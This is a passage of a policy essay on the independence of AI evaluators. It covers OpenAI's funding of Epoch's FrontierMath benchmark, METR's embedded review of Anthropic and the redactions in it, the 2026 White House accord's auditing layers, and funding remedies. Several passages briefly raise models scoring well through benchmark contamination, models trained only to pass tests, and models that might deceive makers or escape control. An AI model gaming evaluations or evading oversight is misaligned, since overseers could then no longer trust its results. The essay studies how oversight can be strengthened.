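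The institute's refusal to certify any model as safe is easier to defend. Nobody has a test that could justify such a certificate, and the institute often has only days or weeks with a model. But a company can still announce that the British government tested its product, which sounds like an endorsement, and the refusal leaves the institute with no verdict to correct that impression.

The institute isn't free of political pressure either. In February 2025, on the day the government gave the institute its present name, the department that runs it also announced a partnership with Anthropic on using AI in public services. That July, the department signed a similar agreement with OpenAI that also covered investment in British data centres. The same ministers therefore want these companies' business and oversee the people who test their models, a milder version of the agriculture ministry's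 position during the BSE epidemic. Nobody has shown that ministers interfered with a finding, though the ease of removing CAISI's leaders hadn't been shown either until one was removed.

### The funding of FrontierMath

An evaluator that takes a company's money may also agree to undisclosed conditions. Such an arrangement damaged Epoch AI, a non-profit research group.

In November 2024 Epoch published FrontierMath, a collection of original mathematics problems that can take specialists hours or days to solve. It kept the problems private so that companies couldn't train their models on the answers. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. That day Epoch added a note to its paper acknowledging OpenAI's support for the benchmark.

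Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying. A contractor for Epoch complained about this on the LessWrong forum in January 2025. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, replied that Epoch's contract had prevented disclosure until around the time of o3's launch, and that it should have negotiated harder to tell contributors earlier. He also confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, and said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them.

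OpenAI may well have kept its word. Epoch's lead mathematician thought the score was genuine, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own tests of the model. A company with access to the problems could also benefit without training on them. Its engineers could try ten versions of a model and keep the one that scored best, or collect practice material on the same kinds of mathematics. The score would then exaggerate how well the model handled new problems.

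Epoch published the terms of the deal, under which OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems. It withheld the solutions to about 50 problems so that it could check whether a model did worse on them. It also promised to tell future contributors more clearly who was funding a project and who could see their work.

In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3, which solved about 10% of the problems. The difference between this score and OpenAI's isn't evidence of cheating, because OpenAI had tested a different version in December and had probably let it use more computing power, and Epoch had changed the set of problems. But a buyer would get very different ideas of what the product can do from the two scores, and only Epoch's was for the version on sale.

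Withholding some FrontierMath solutions from OpenAI is a better safeguard than disclosing that OpenAI paid for the benchmark. Readers who know about the funding still have to guess how much to discount a model's score. They have much less to guess if the model does equally well on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has never seen. Few questions about catastrophic risk have an answer key that an evaluator could withhold.

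### METR inside Anthropic

METR avoids Epoch's problem by relying on donations. It takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it accepts free use of their models. Anthropic gave METR free tokens, the units in which it charges for its models, for a study of the company in autumn 2026, and METR used most of them to analyse data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The free tokens are a small benefit compared with a fee. Access to the models matters far more, because METR couldn't do this work without it.

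Outside evaluators' access grew quickly in 2026. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. According to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, the team's six members have company hardware and office space, and Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic still had the right to remove confidential information, according to METR's statements about its reviews.

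| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could see | Anthropic's rights over the text | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of misalignment risks, 20 October | An internal version of the company's risk report | Veto publication or redact anything | Nothing |
| Review of risks from automated research, 5 November | The private risk report and extensive internal data | Redact non-public information | Some material, with important redactions described by METR |
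| Assessment of the pace of research, 5 November | Internal data and about fifteen staff interviews over eleven weeks | Redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic removed nothing under the terms that gave it the most control. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight and based it on a single document. They made small changes after hearing from the company but kept all their conclusions. METR could share less of its evidence when it had learned more. An evaluator who has seen little confidential information has little to redact, so a lack of redactions can be a sign of shallow access.

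Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR stated that, with the exceptions it marked, none of the companies had held back anything important to its conclusions.

In November METR tried to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast, and the result of its main measure fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included other developers' models.

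Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that fits two years of progress into one. In August, the company's public report said that AI had sped up progress significantly but had not doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was a speed-up by a factor of just under two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that a higher overall figure was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. Measurements this rough can't distinguish 1.97 from 2, but the public wording placed the company below its own threshold.

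In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its early warning threshold. The public and internal versions of the report differed in confidence, which an outsider with only the public version couldn't have noticed. This is the best argument for giving evaluators deep access, and readers don't need to follow the technical evidence to understand it, only to know that someone compared the company's public statements with its internal ones.

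METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic in May, finding that the same part of an earlier risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR thought was too small and too coarsely worded to reveal much about the risk. When a company controls an evaluator's access, the evaluator's criticism is more convincing than its praise, for the same reason that a conflicted evaluator's warning can be more convincing than an independent one's.

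The November evidence is much harder for anyone else to check. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said its redactions removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This may be a good reason, since a safety review that helped rivals move faster would defeat its purpose, but a company with something to hide could give the same reason. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, though in Barrios and colleagues' survey, a company's right to review results reduced trust in a study more than any other arrangement.

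Before these reviews appeared, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the evidence itself should be public. An accountant can check accounts against settled rules, but there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A company's training may only have taught its models to do well on the tests. Because the field is so young, an evaluator's private judgment may be wrong in ways that other researchers would spot if they could see the data. O'Neill's doubts about transparency don't really rebut this argument, because the readers Cotra has in mind for the evidence are specialists.

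Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. Gyges also quoted METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. In financial auditing, an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw.

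The November reviews weaken the complaint about social ties, since METR published conclusions that embarrassed Anthropic, though it might still have been harsher on people it had no ties to. The reviews don't change the point about authority. METR can tell the public that a threshold may have been crossed, but it can't make the company act. Staffing is also a serious limit. Bot Mutiny estimated METR's effort as equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, at a company with thousands of employees.

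### The auditors due by 31 December

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is one company's choice. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September, is meant to bring outside checks to all six: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it asks each company for four layers of control:

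- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. The companies did not agree on dates, which Stan lists, until December.

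| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

Under this schedule, each company has to choose its auditor a month before it needs to have the standards that the auditor will presumably check, but a careful auditor would want to see those standards before agreeing what to examine. A company could also write undemanding standards and then truthfully report that an outsider had confirmed it met them.

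Desai (2026) pointed out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord also doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence means or how to deal with conflicts of interest. A firm could help a company design its controls and then assess them. It could also agree to leave the most serious risks out of its examination, and customers might read its favourable report as a verdict on the whole system. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits, so she would gain if the government required accreditation. But anyone can check her point against the accord, which is two pages long.

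In 2023, AI companies promised the White House that outsiders would test their models, but O'Brien and Miller reported that the commitments didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Three years later, a company still chooses its own auditor and presumably pays for the audit. The administration hasn't said how it will monitor whether the companies keep their commitments, according to the story carried by ABC News.

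Anthropic's list of evaluators shows why a definition of independence would help. Besides METR, Anthropic is working with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, and Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but it agreed in December 2025 to train about 30,000 of its staff on Anthropic's models and sell services built on them. A bad report could hurt that business. Nobody has written a rule that settles whether this disqualifies Accenture, so different companies can reach different answers.

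The board committee is the accord's most useful addition, because an auditor who reports to independent directors is less exposed to pressure from the managers whose work is under review. But under the four layers, the auditor's findings go to the board and not to the public, so people outside the company may learn only that it hired an auditor.

### Who should choose and pay the auditor

Some of the best evidence on paying auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting plants had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that gave about half of 473 plants a different system. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund and went to plants chosen at random. A second team repeated some of their measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more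 for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit on particles in their smoke, but the true figure was 59%. Even if all of those reports were correct, 52 of every 93 plants that passed were over the limit. A pass lowered the chance that a plant was over the limit only from 59% to 56%, so the audits were almost worthless. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely pass a plant. The plants then cut their emissions, probably because they expected auditors to report them honestly.

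The researchers introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. The repeat measurements may have been essential, and AI evaluation has no close equivalent. A second team can measure emissions from the same chimney, but it can't easily check a judgment that a model is unlikely to deceive its makers. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and many auditors to assign, whereas a lottery among five or six qualified AI evaluators would often give a company the one it would have picked anyway.

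If every AI developer paid into a common fund according to its size, an evaluator could write a harsh report about one of them without losing that company's money. The United States has used this method to oversee financial auditors. A 2002 law, passed after the energy company Enron collapsed, created a board to inspect them and funded it with a levy on listed companies. A levy wouldn't be enough if each AI company could still choose its evaluator, because evaluators would compete to be chosen. The industry might also lobby for a smaller fund.

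A legal right of access addresses a different problem, the evaluator's fear of losing permission. The American nuclear regulator keeps inspectors at every operating power plant. Its rules require the owner to give them free office space and the same access as regular employees. Anthropic has offered METR something close to this, but a nuclear company can't withdraw the access after an unwelcome report. In Europe, the AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate the most general AI models and appoint independent experts to help. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But access is of little use without people who know what to look for, as the American aviation authority found when it left so much of the checking to Boeing's employees.

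| Remedy | Dependence it reduces | What it doesn't solve |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees | On one client's money | Companies may still choose lenient evaluators |
| Assigned auditors | On being hired again | Few evaluators are qualified, and many know the people they assess |
| Legal right of access | On the company's permission | Evaluators still need expert staff |
| Right to publish | On the approval of a company or minister | Some findings really are dangerous to publish |

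A right to publish is the easiest of these to introduce, because companies could put it in the contracts they sign this month. METR's terms already contain part of it. A stronger version would let a company propose redactions, but someone with no stake in the result would decide on them, and there would be a deadline for publishing the rest. The same right would have helped CAISI in June if it had come from a law that the White House couldn't set aside.

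A public body would have to assign auditors and manage a common fund, and CAISI is the obvious candidate in the United States because it has the technical staff and existing agreements with the companies. But if the White House can replace its director in four days, companies might expect the institute to assign them hostile or gentle auditors depending on whether the White House favours them. Congress would have to make the institute's leaders harder to remove before giving them the power to choose auditors.
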